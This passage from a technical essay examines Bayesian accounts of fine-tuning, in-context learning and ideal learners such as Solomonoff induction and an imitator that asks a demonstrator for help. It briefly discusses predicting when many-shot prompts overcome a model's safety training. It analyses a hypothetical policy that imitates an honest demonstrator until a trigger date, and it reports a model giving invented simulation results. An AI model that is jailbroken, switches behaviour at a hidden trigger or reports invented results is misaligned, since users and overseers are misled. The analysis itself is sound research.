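To avoid this problem, the prior can describe the neighbourhood of the network that fine-tuning starts from. Replacing the pull towards zero in the Langevin derivation with a pull towards the starting parameters $\theta_0$ gives a normal prior centred on $\theta_0$, with variance $T/\gamma$. A function has a high prior if it takes up much of the parameter space near $\theta_0$, so the prior favours behaviour that the network can reach with small changes over behaviour it would have to learn from scratch. The earlier reservations about SGD also apply here.

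A language model can continue text as many kinds of author would, so we can instead treat these characters as the hypotheses and fine-tuning as a change in their weights. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.7 to a careful programmer and 0.3 to a careless one. We then fine-tune it on a piece of insecure code that the careful programmer would write with probability 0.01 and the careless one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the careless programmer's weight rises to about 0.96. If that character is careless about other things too, the model's behaviour would also change on subjects that aren't in the fine-tuning data.

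A gradient step on the same example does something different, even if the network really does contain a mixture of this kind. Let each weight be $\pi_k = e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, where the $a_k$ are adjustable parameters, and let $r_k$ be the weight that Bayes' rule would give character $k$ after the example. Differentiating the log-probability of the example shows that a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $a_k$ by

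$$\Delta a_k = \eta\,(r_k - \pi_k)$$

So the step, like Bayes' rule, raises the weight of the character that predicted the example better, but by a different amount. With $\eta$ at 0.1, one step takes the careless programmer from 0.30 to about 0.33, while Bayes' rule gives 0.96. Repeating the step on the same example keeps raising the weight, past 0.96 and towards 1, whereas Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once. How far fine-tuning shifts the model between characters therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, as well as on the evidence in the examples.

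This account also mixes the training-process and trained-model readings. Training does the updating, but the hypotheses are characters that a single trained network can already represent, and the weight given to each character is supposed to exist inside that network. Whether a trained network holds anything like these weights depends on what it does with its input.

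## The view that the model describes what a trained network does with its input

Anything a trained network learns from a prompt must be represented in its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes for each input. On the trained-model reading, Bayes' rule describes how those activations, or at least the resulting predictions, change as the network processes more of the prompt.

Suppose a language model is reading a document that might come from a news agency, a satirical website or a novelist imitating a news agency. It updates the probabilities of these hypotheses with each *token* (a word or part of a word) it reads. If news reports were common in the training data and satire was rare, the network should initially give news a higher probability than satire, and a joke in the third paragraph should change its predictions for the fourth.

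The prior here measures how often a kind of source appeared in the training data, not how much of the parameter space computes a given function. A source can be common in the data and still be hard for the network to imitate.

### Why log loss favours Bayesian predictions

Developers train language models to minimise *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training sequences come from a mixture of tasks. Each sequence has a task $\theta$, drawn with probability $\pi(\theta)$, which generates its items one by one. The network receives the items but never the task.

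After some history $h$, the probability that the next item is $x$ is an average over the tasks, each weighted by its probability given $h$:

$$p(x \mid h) = \sum_\theta w(\theta \mid h)\,p(x \mid \theta, h), \qquad w(\theta \mid h) \propto \pi(\theta)\,p(h \mid \theta)$$

This is mixture prediction with $\pi$ as the prior. If the network predicts $q(x \mid h)$ instead, its expected log loss on the next item is

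$$-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log q(x \mid h) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy of $p$, doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. So the network that makes the Bayesian prediction after every history has the lowest possible expected loss.

A small example shows why the optimum is the mixture and not the single best hypothesis. Half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After three heads, the biased coin has a posterior weight of about 0.85, and the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.84. MAP prediction, which uses only the biased coin, would give 0.90, and its average loss on the fourth toss would be about 0.024 bits higher than the mixture's.

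Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, score networks by the KL divergence of their predictions from the Bayesian prediction. They rely on the same fact, that training on log loss amounts in expectation to minimising this divergence. They also point out that training on many tasks builds the prior into the parameters, so a user can't normally change it without retraining the network.

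The derivation does not specify how the network computes its predictions. A table with one entry for each history would have the same loss as a network that tracks a weight for every task. The derivation also does not determine the network's behaviour after histories that never occur in training, since they contribute nothing to the expected loss. It assumes that training reaches the minimum expected loss, which real training may not do.

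The loss also doesn't single out a list of hypotheses, because it depends only on the probabilities of whole sequences. We described the data as coming from two coins, but someone could often split the same probabilities into different hypotheses. When a researcher says that a network gives satire a weight of 0.3, the category of satire may come from the researcher rather than the network.

### How far a real network is from the optimum

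*An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2021), first stated this view for language models. In their account, the examples in a prompt help the network infer which of the hidden concepts behind its training documents the prompt shares. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, summarise the result as showing that transformers can make posterior predictions when their training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between unseen states and produce a symbol at each one.

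Wakayama and Suzuki ask how close a network of finite size, trained on finite data, gets to the Bayesian prediction. They study regression, where the network sees pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from an unknown function $f$ and has to predict the function's value at a new input. With squared error, the best prediction after context $D$ is the posterior mean of $f(x)$, and the expected error of any prediction $M$ splits in two:

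$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - M)^2 \mid D\right] = \left(M - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid D]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid D)$$

They call the average of the first part the *Bayes gap* and the average of the second the *posterior variance*. Suppose the context leaves an 80% chance that the value is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 3. The posterior mean is 1.4 and the posterior variance is 0.64. A network that answers 1.5 has an expected squared error of 0.65, of which only 0.01 comes from the difference between its answer and the posterior mean.

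More training can shrink the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which shrinks only with more examples in the prompt. For a network that computes $m$ features and is trained on $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap, up to logarithmic factors, by a sum of three terms. The first falls as $m$ grows, because a larger network can approximate the Bayesian rule more closely. The second is proportional to $m/(pN)$ and rises with $m$, because a larger network needs more data to fit. The third is $1/N$.

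The analysis also covers training data that mix several types of task, such as straight lines and more complicated curves. The posterior over types concentrates exponentially fast with the number of examples, so a short prompt is usually enough to identify the type, and the remaining error depends on how hard that type of task is. If the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

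The word "provably" in the title applies only to the network with the lowest training error in a certain family, which gradient descent may not find. The networks in that family use a simplified transformer that averages the features of all the examples with equal weight, so their answers don't depend on the order of the examples. A Bayesian's answers shouldn't either when the order carries no information. Ordinary transformers don't guarantee this, and much of the evidence against the trained-model reading concerns order.

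### Two Bayesian predictors in one network

Researchers who generate the training tasks themselves can calculate the Bayesian prediction exactly and compare a network's predictions with it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for transformers trained from scratch in three settings. In the first, the network receives a series of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next one. In the second, it receives inputs and outputs of a noisy linear function and has to predict the next output. In the third, it receives noisy items with labels, then a noisy copy of one of them, and has to predict the copy's label.

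In each setting they drew a fixed number $D$ of tasks from a broad distribution, such as $D$ urns with random proportions, and trained the network only on sequences from those tasks. This gives two candidates for the Bayesian prediction. The *memorising predictor* has a prior that covers only the $D$ training tasks, while the *generalising predictor* has a prior that covers the whole distribution the tasks came from.

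The two predictors can differ greatly. Suppose the urns hold only red and blue balls, and training used just two urns, one 20% red and the other 70% red. The network is then given 100 draws from a new urn, 50 of them red. The memorising predictor calculates odds of about 800,000 to 1 for the second training urn over the first, so it gives a probability of 0.70 that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor gives 0.50 if every proportion was equally likely beforehand. But the memorising predictor does better on sequences from the two training urns, and it is the one that follows from the log-loss derivation.

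With few tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they first came close to the generalising predictor and then drifted towards the memorising one as training went on. Earlier researchers had seen both effects. Raventós and colleagues reported the effect of the number of tasks, in linear regression, in their 2023 paper *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Wurgaft and colleagues explain that "non-Bayesian" is meant relative to the training tasks, because a network that matches the generalising predictor isn't making the optimal prediction for the data it trained on.

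That is a real failure of the simple version of the trained-model reading, in which the prior is just the frequency of tasks in training. Wurgaft and colleagues respond by adding a second Bayesian model on top of the first. They treat the two predictors, $M$ and $G$, as hypotheses, let training update the weights on them, and take the network's output to be the weighted average of their predictions. After $N$ training steps, the weights satisfy

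$$\log \frac{w(M)}{w(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run each. The memorising predictor must store every training task, so its complexity grows with $D$. As in the free-energy formula, complexity matters most at first, but the memorising predictor's better fit eventually outweighs it, so the network generalises before it memorises.

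The exponent $1-\alpha$ is a departure from Bayes' rule, which would count every training example in full. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues justify the exponent by the way neural networks' losses usually fall with more data. It also affects how long generalisation lasts. Setting the log odds to zero gives the changeover

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

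so with $\alpha$ at 0.5, doubling the complexity difference makes the changeover come four times as late. Extra tasks raise the complexity difference, and once there are enough of them the two predictors give similar answers, so $\Delta L$ becomes very small. The changeover can then be too late for anyone to see. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that with enough tasks, more training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues instead found a slow drift towards memorisation even there, as their formula predicts.

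They fitted three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs, using only some combinations of $N$ and $D$, and then predicted the outputs for the rest. Across all conditions, the model explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. It matched 92% of their classifications, and its predictions in the urn setting had a rank correlation of 0.97 with theirs. The weight it gave to the memorising predictor also correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of how close each network was to that predictor, although they hadn't fitted the model to this measure.

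So two readings can be true of one network at the same time. Training shifts weight between $M$ and $G$, and each of these updates on the context. But this account of training differs from the one in the previous section. If $P_B$ gives the memorising function a probability of 0.3, we expect three training runs in ten to produce it. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, a weight of 0.3 means that a single network's predictions lie 30% of the way from $G$ to $M$. Someone could test which account fits by repeating one training run many times near the changeover and checking whether the networks' predictions all fall between $G$ and $M$ or split into two groups.

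The fit has limits that matter when applying it to a large language model. Only two predictors were serious candidates, and the researchers knew both in advance. They tested the fitted model on sequences from the training tasks, not on new ones. They also had to fit the strength of the complexity penalty, which became weaker in wider networks. For text from the internet, nobody can write down the memorising predictor or the distribution that "the tasks" came from.

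### Context as evidence and steering as a change of prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to an existing language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a particular character would, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They also used *activation steering*, in which a researcher takes the difference between a network's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the network runs.

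Their hypotheses are the character and its absence. Each example in the prompt counts as evidence for the character, and steering changes the prior. The log odds of the character are then

$$\log \frac{w(c)}{w(c')} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is now the number of examples in the prompt, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ is the log odds without either. The probability of an answer in character follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and steering slides the curve left or right.

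Behaviour can change abruptly. With the invented values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the network answers in character about 2% of the time when it has no examples, and it needs 64 examples to reach 50%. Steering with a strength of 2 reduces that number to 16. Without steering, 16 examples would raise the probability to only 12%. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters to part of the data and predicted the rest, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five characters. Their predictions of the number of examples needed to reach 50% correlated at 0.97 with the measured values.

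This is useful for predicting when a long prompt will overcome a model's safety training, as in many-shot jailbreaking. It is weaker as evidence for Bayesian inference, because the formula makes the log odds a sum of two effects and would fit any system in which examples and steering act additively, whether or not the system contained anything like a belief. The label "prior" is also partly a convention. Bigelow and colleagues apply it to steering because the shift is the same for every input, but a constant piece of extra evidence would have the same effect in Bayes' rule.

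They also acknowledge that they considered only two hypotheses at a time and that the Bayesian model fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers of the network, and in some language models it had no clear effect. They leave open how the network carries out the updating.

### The martingale test

A more demanding test doesn't need a fitted model of the network. Suppose the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. Before seeing the next two tosses, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses respect this fact should give both the same probability of heads. If it samples the next toss from its own prediction, updates on that sample and predicts again, its predictions should on average stay the same. Statisticians call a sequence of predictions with this property a *martingale*.

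Take a learner who considers every bias of the coin equally likely and has seen one head. It gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it then imagines another head, its prediction rises to 3/4, and if it imagines a tail, the prediction falls to 1/2. It imagines a head two times in three, so the average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Suppose another learner also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.8 after an imagined head. Its average prediction is 0.70, so it has become more confident of heads without seeing any new tosses.

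Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this effect an "introspective hallucination". They illustrate the harm with a company that reviews its 100-patient drug trial after 50 patients. The company asks a language model to simulate the other 50 and uses the results to decide whether to continue. If the model's predictions aren't a martingale, its estimate of the drug's benefit can depend on the order in which it simulates the patients, even though that order carries no information.

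Falck and colleagues tested language models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 on simulated coin tosses, on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and on short descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease. They gave each model some data, had it generate more, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and on the patient descriptions, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed from the Bayesian model. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

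I think that conclusion needs a qualification, because the test assumes hypotheses in which order doesn't matter. A language model's predictions always define a consistent probability for every sequence of tokens, even when it fails the martingale test. It fails when its prediction for the next item differs from its prediction for a later one, and a Bayesian may have reason to predict them differently. If the prior includes coins whose bias changes as they wear, or texts that list tosses and then start discussing them, an exact Bayesian will fail too. We should expect a perfect Bayesian trained on ordinary text to fail sometimes, since order usually matters in text.

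Falck and colleagues partly allow for this. They imagine a model with a small chance of slipping out of the coin-tossing task at each step, and calculate that a 1% chance per step gives a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 steps. For this reason they put more weight on short sequences and removed outliers. Their standard of comparison also depended little on the choice of prior, since reasonable priors over a coin's bias give nearly the same predictions after 50 tosses. So the results do count against the claim that these models treat a list of tosses as a statistician would.

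Developers had also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why the older GPT-3 did better on the coins. The log-loss derivation applies to a network trained to predict its data. Once developers fine-tune the network to produce answers people prefer, it no longer has to make the Bayesian prediction for the original text or any other.

### What order sensitivity costs

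Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers fail exact tests of this kind, but ask how much these failures increase log loss. If the data come from the Bayesian reference model, a network's expected extra loss is the sum, over all steps, of the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the network's. They split this extra loss into the part that would remain if we averaged the network's predictions over all orders of the examples and the part added by using just one order.

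Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.65, and the network gives 0.60 with the examples in one order and 0.70 with them in the other. The average is 0.65, so the network is Bayesian in expectation over orders, but each actual prediction is off by 0.05. This raises the expected log loss by about 0.008 bits in either order.

With 256 examples, Chlon and colleagues measured an extra loss of 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no sequences and 0.011 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. To avoid infinite losses, they mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the networks' predictions before scoring them.

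A test with that many examples can't show whether the network is Bayesian, though, because a learner that just copies the observed frequencies would do almost as well. The two methods differ most when there is little data. After a single symbol, the frequency-copying learner gives every other symbol a probability of zero. Chlon and colleagues found that in such cases the networks' predictions, averaged over different orders of the symbols, were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency-copying one. They weren't consistently closer to it than to another simple rule, which adds one to every count before calculating the frequencies. But that rule is the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior, so this comparison is only between two priors.

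Chlon and colleagues also traced the order sensitivity to the *positional encoding*, the signal of each token's position that designers supply to a transformer. When they reset the positions within Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to start at the same place, the variance due to order fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers that they trained without any positional encoding, and with an output layer that ignores order, showed essentially no variance due to order. But resetting the positions badly damaged the predictions in a task where the first example had a special meaning, and a network that has to read ordinary text also needs information about position.

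How much sensitivity to order worsens predictions also depends on the task. Averaging over orders improved the log loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.0023 nats per question (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered factual questions from an unordered collection of passages, averaging improved the log loss by 0.104 nats per token, about 45 times as much.

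Average log loss, a natural measure for comparing predictors, can hide the failures that worry alignment researchers. For example, a network might make the Bayesian prediction except on one input in a million. On that input, it assigns probability $2^{-20}$ to an outcome that should have probability 1/2, and that outcome occurs. This adds 19 bits to the loss on that input but only about 0.00002 bits to the average over all inputs. A network with an extra average loss of 0.011 bits could make many such mistakes.

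### Tests on newer models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave language models the prior and the likelihoods and asked for the posterior. They generated fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments that could help distinguish the classes. A model chose an experiment, saw the result, stated a probability for each class and chose again. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with an exact Bayesian agent. They also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals and checked the final probabilities against the models' own judgements about each question.

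Models that answered without first writing out any reasoning, including recent ones such as Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6, ended up giving the correct answer a probability more than 0.3 lower on average than the Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the recent models came close to the exact posterior in the simpler protein worlds, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent at finding the right class. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In harder worlds, where the likelihoods have no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported invented results because it had no way to run one. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

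The model succeeded here by applying Bayes' rule in its written reasoning, using the hypotheses and prior given in the prompt. A model can do this even if its next-token predictions depart from Bayes' rule, so this is a different kind of success from the one the log-loss derivation predicts. The failures without reasoning, such as GPT-4's incoherent answers, concern only probabilities stated on request. The written calculation may still matter more to someone who wants to know how a deployed model weighs evidence, because the model's actions can follow from it.

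Filbry and colleagues also checked whether stated probabilities obey basic rules, such as that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, models broke the rules more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke them in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. A Bayesian with a fixed prior should be consistent across conversations too, unless the wording of each question counts as evidence about who is asking and what kind of answer would follow.

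Models seem to update less well in long interactions, even when they do well in short ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures the correlation between a model's changes in belief and the changes that Bayes' rule would require given its other beliefs. It uses both the beliefs the model states and those researchers can read from its activations. It reports that updating is roughly Bayesian at first but deteriorates as the interaction goes on. Falck and colleagues similarly found that longer generated sequences failed more often. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adapts their martingale test to ordinary question answering by checking a model's successive predictions against one another, since there may be no true likelihood to compare them with.

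### Bayesian behaviour and Bayesian computation

Nearly all of these comparisons look only at outputs, so they do not show whether anything inside the network keeps track of the weights. Cognitive scientists have long argued about the same question in people. In 2011, Jones and Love objected in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that many Bayesian models of the mind explained behaviour as optimal while ignoring the processes that produce it. They warned that a modeller with enough freedom to choose the prior and the likelihood can make a great deal of behaviour look rational.

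In 2012, Griffiths and colleagues answered a related critique by defending Bayesian models as accounts at Marr's computational level, which don't imply that the brain performs Bayesian calculations. The philosopher Michael Rescorla takes a more realist position, especially about perception. He argues that the success of Bayesian models gives us reason to think the perceptual system really has something like the probabilities they describe.

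Wurgaft and colleagues side with the first kind of defence. They present their work as *rational analysis*, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under constraints. They write that the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Jones and Love's objection applies here, because fewer results count against the theory if a simplicity preference can account for departures from the optimum for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing the form of the preference in advance and by predicting behaviour under training conditions that they hadn't used for fitting. But their evidence doesn't require $M$ and $G$ to exist as separate parts of the network.

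Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out what it represents internally. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and looked in the activations for *belief states*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state after seeing the symbols so far. Each belief state can be plotted as a point, and the possible points sometimes form a fractal. A linear map from the activations reproduced this shape. The activations also held information about the future beyond the next symbol, which is hard to explain if the network stores only its prediction of the next symbol.

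A linear map can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it, so Chlon and colleagues tested use directly. In sequences of zeros and ones, a Bayesian needs to know only the number of ones so far and the length of the sequence. A linear map could read both from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B almost perfectly. They then ran the network on two sequences with different counts and copied a small part of the activations from the first run into the second. This moved the second run's prediction 85 to 88% of the way to the first run's, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

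So the network does use the counts, but whether this makes it Bayesian inside is partly a matter of definition. For a coin, the two counts determine the whole posterior, so a network that stores them has stored the posterior in compressed form. But it could also calculate a slightly adjusted frequency from them without ever representing a range of possible biases. Its behaviour on this task would be the same in either case. A task in which the prior changes separately from the evidence would be needed to distinguish these possibilities, since a network that represents both the prior and the evidence should be able to combine them in new ways.

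Zhu and colleagues came close to such a task. They trained a small transformer on inputs containing 20 datasets generated with the same prior, followed by the dataset it had to predict. The first 20 gave the network evidence about which prior to use. For linear regression, its predictions were almost identical to those of a Bayesian calculation that infers the prior from the same datasets. But the network had been trained for exactly this skill, so the match on familiar priors could still come from a shortcut.

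In training, the average coefficient under the prior always lay between −8 and 8, and the Bayesian calculation assumed the same range. When Zhu and colleagues tested priors outside this range, with few examples from the target dataset, the transformer's predictions were closer to the correct ones than the Bayesian calculation's. They conjecture that the network extrapolates to new priors. The network can't have been carrying out the same calculation, even though the two had agreed almost perfectly within the range, because the calculation gives no weight to averages outside it. The difference improved the predictions here, but training had not constrained what the network would do outside the range, and another network might have done worse.

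## The view that the model describes an ideal learner, or one to be built

How well a Bayesian ideal performs depends on its prior. With a wider prior, the Bayesian calculation would probably have matched Zhu and colleagues' transformer outside the training range too.

People use such an ideal for three purposes. One is as a standard for judging how well a learner did with the evidence it had. To support such a standard, we need an argument that no other learner would have done much better, and a reason to accept the prior. The behaviour of existing machines is irrelevant.

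Others claim that the ideal is a limit that capable learners approach as they get more data and computation. Testing this prediction requires measuring whether the gap between real learners and the ideal shrinks as learners improve, on rare inputs as well as on average.

The ideal can also be a specification for engineers. A theorem can establish that a machine meeting the specification would be safe. It takes separate evidence to show whether anyone can build a machine that comes close to meeting it, and whether such a machine would be safe enough.

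### Solomonoff induction

The best-known ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that could be generating the sequence, including programs that use random numbers. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, and the learner averages the programs' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

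The main guarantee has a short proof, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives in general form. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence $x$, and let $h$ be any hypothesis on the list, with prior $w$. Then

$$M(x) = \sum_{h'} w(h')\,P(x \mid h') \;\ge\; w\,P(x \mid h)$$

because the sum includes the term for $h$ and no term is negative. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

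$$-\log M(x) \;\le\; -\log P(x \mid h) + \log\frac{1}{w}$$

The probability the mixture assigns to a sequence is the product of its successive predictions, so the left side is the mixture's total log loss. This total is at most $\log(1/w)$ bits more than that of $h$, however long the sequence. If $h$ is the truth, this limits the total extra loss from not knowing it at the start.

A true hypothesis with a prior of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, gives a limit of 20 bits. Over a million predictions, that is an average of 0.00002 bits per prediction, but the loss needn't be spread evenly. The mixture could give the true outcome a probability of 1/2 on 20 occasions when the true hypothesis gave it a probability of 1, or one in a million on a single such occasion.

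The inequality holds for every sequence and every hypothesis on the list, so the mixture does nearly as well as the best hypothesis even if none of them is true. The proof works for any finite or countable list of hypotheses, whether or not they are programs, as long as each has a positive prior.

### What the universal version adds

Most philosophers who work on induction hold that no prior is right for every situation. Similarly, in machine learning, every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help with some data and hurt with other data. Advocates of Solomonoff induction claim that it is an exception, and Sterkenburg examines that claim.

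He distinguishes two senses in which a predictor could be universal. A reliable predictor converges to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. An optimal predictor has a total loss that never exceeds that of any computable predictor by more than a constant. Optimality is the more modest aim, because any prediction method that people can use is presumably computable, while nature may not be. A mixture over all computable sources is universal in both senses.

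This universal mixture isn't computable, for a reason that goes back to an argument by Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by computing its prediction at each step and choosing the symbol to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit per symbol, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 symbols. Because a program generated the sequence, some other computable predictor would have had no loss at all. No computable predictor can therefore be universal, and if only computable predictors count as methods, the universal mixture isn't a method.

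Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970 with a wider class of hypotheses, which includes programs that may stop producing output. A computer can approximate the probabilities of sequences under these hypotheses from below. Putnam's argument still applies to computable predictors based on the mixture of these hypotheses, although the mixture itself seems to escape it by belonging to the same class. A prediction is a ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities, and a computer can't approximate the ratio from below. Its estimates eventually converge, but the user never knows how far off they still are and has to stop the computation at some point to get a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument covers.

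Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simple explanations. The usual definition gives shorter programs more weight, but the guarantee comes only from giving every hypothesis some weight, and the same class of predictors can also be defined without giving short descriptions a special role. A program's length also depends on the programming language. For any particular sequence, two choices of language can give probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

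Sterkenburg's criticism is most damaging to the idea that machine learning progresses through ever better approximations to Solomonoff induction. He points out that for any computable predictor, we could choose a language and a cap on computation under which that predictor counts as an approximation. The description would therefore fit any state of the field, so we learn nothing from it about the current one. Someone could make the claim testable by fixing the language and the cap in advance, but would then have to defend those choices, and the universality of Solomonoff induction wouldn't help to justify them.

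Sterkenburg applies this to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2025 paper by Mingard and others. They found that networks with random parameters favour functions with short compressed descriptions, and they suggested exploring the link with the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he thinks the suggested link adds little, because a real network has one particular bias and the useful question is which kinds of data suit it.

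The critique does not affect the $\log(1/w)$ bound for shorter lists of hypotheses. A designer can choose a list that a computer can handle, give up universality, and keep the guarantee relative to that list. Cohen and colleagues do this in one version of their imitator, which considers only programs that run in linear time.

### An imitator that asks for help

Their imitator keeps a posterior over the demonstrator's possible policies, based only on the demonstrator's own actions. If $a_k$ is the action at step $k$ and $h_k$ is the history before it,

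$$w(\pi \mid h) \propto w(\pi) \prod_{k \,:\, \text{demonstrator acted}} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)$$

The imitator then ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps a top set. The policy in position $n$ belongs to the set if

$$w(\pi_n \mid h) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h)$$

so it must have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more policies.

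For each possible action $a$, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it:

$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \text{top set}} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

It takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and, with the remaining probability $\theta$, asks the demonstrator to act. If the top policies agree exactly, $\theta$ is zero and it acts alone.

The three hypotheses from the start of this report illustrate the rule. The demonstrator answers yes-or-no questions correctly, so the honest hypothesis is true, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. At first all three hypotheses are in the top set. The honest and imitating ones give the correct answer a probability of 1 and the poor one gives it 1/2, so the lowest probability is 1/2 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The imitator therefore answers correctly half the time and asks half the time. After two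 demonstrations, the poor hypothesis has a weight of 0.077 and drops out. The other two agree, so the imitator answers alone until the date.

On the date, the honest hypothesis gives "no" a probability of 0 and the imitating hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0. The lowest probability for each answer is therefore 0, so the imitator is certain to ask for help. Mixture prediction would have given "no" a probability of about two in three. The demonstrator answers "yes", which eliminates the imitating hypothesis. The poor hypothesis now has a weight of 0.11, enough to return to the top set, so the imitator asks half the time until one more demonstration removes it. By then the imitator has asked four questions in all.

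This depends on $\alpha$ being small enough. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the imitating hypothesis would be the only one in the top set from the start, and the imitator would output "no" on the date without querying anyone.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior. To see why, let $w_t$ be its current weight, $\mu(a)$ the probability it gives to the next action, and $\xi(a)$ the mixture's probability. An action $a$ changes the weight to $w_t\,\mu(a)/\xi(a)$. The expected value of one over the new weight is

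$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\xi(a)}{w_t\,\mu(a)} \le \frac{1}{w_t}$$

So the inverse of the true policy's weight doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value, so the true policy's weight has at most an $\alpha/w$ chance of ever falling from $w$ to $\alpha$. As long as its weight stays above $\alpha$, the true policy is in the top set, because the weights it is compared with add up to at most 1.

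In the example, $w$ is 1/4, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 guarantees only a 60% chance. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0025 raises this to 99%, but the imitator then needs eight demonstrations instead of two to drop the poor hypothesis.

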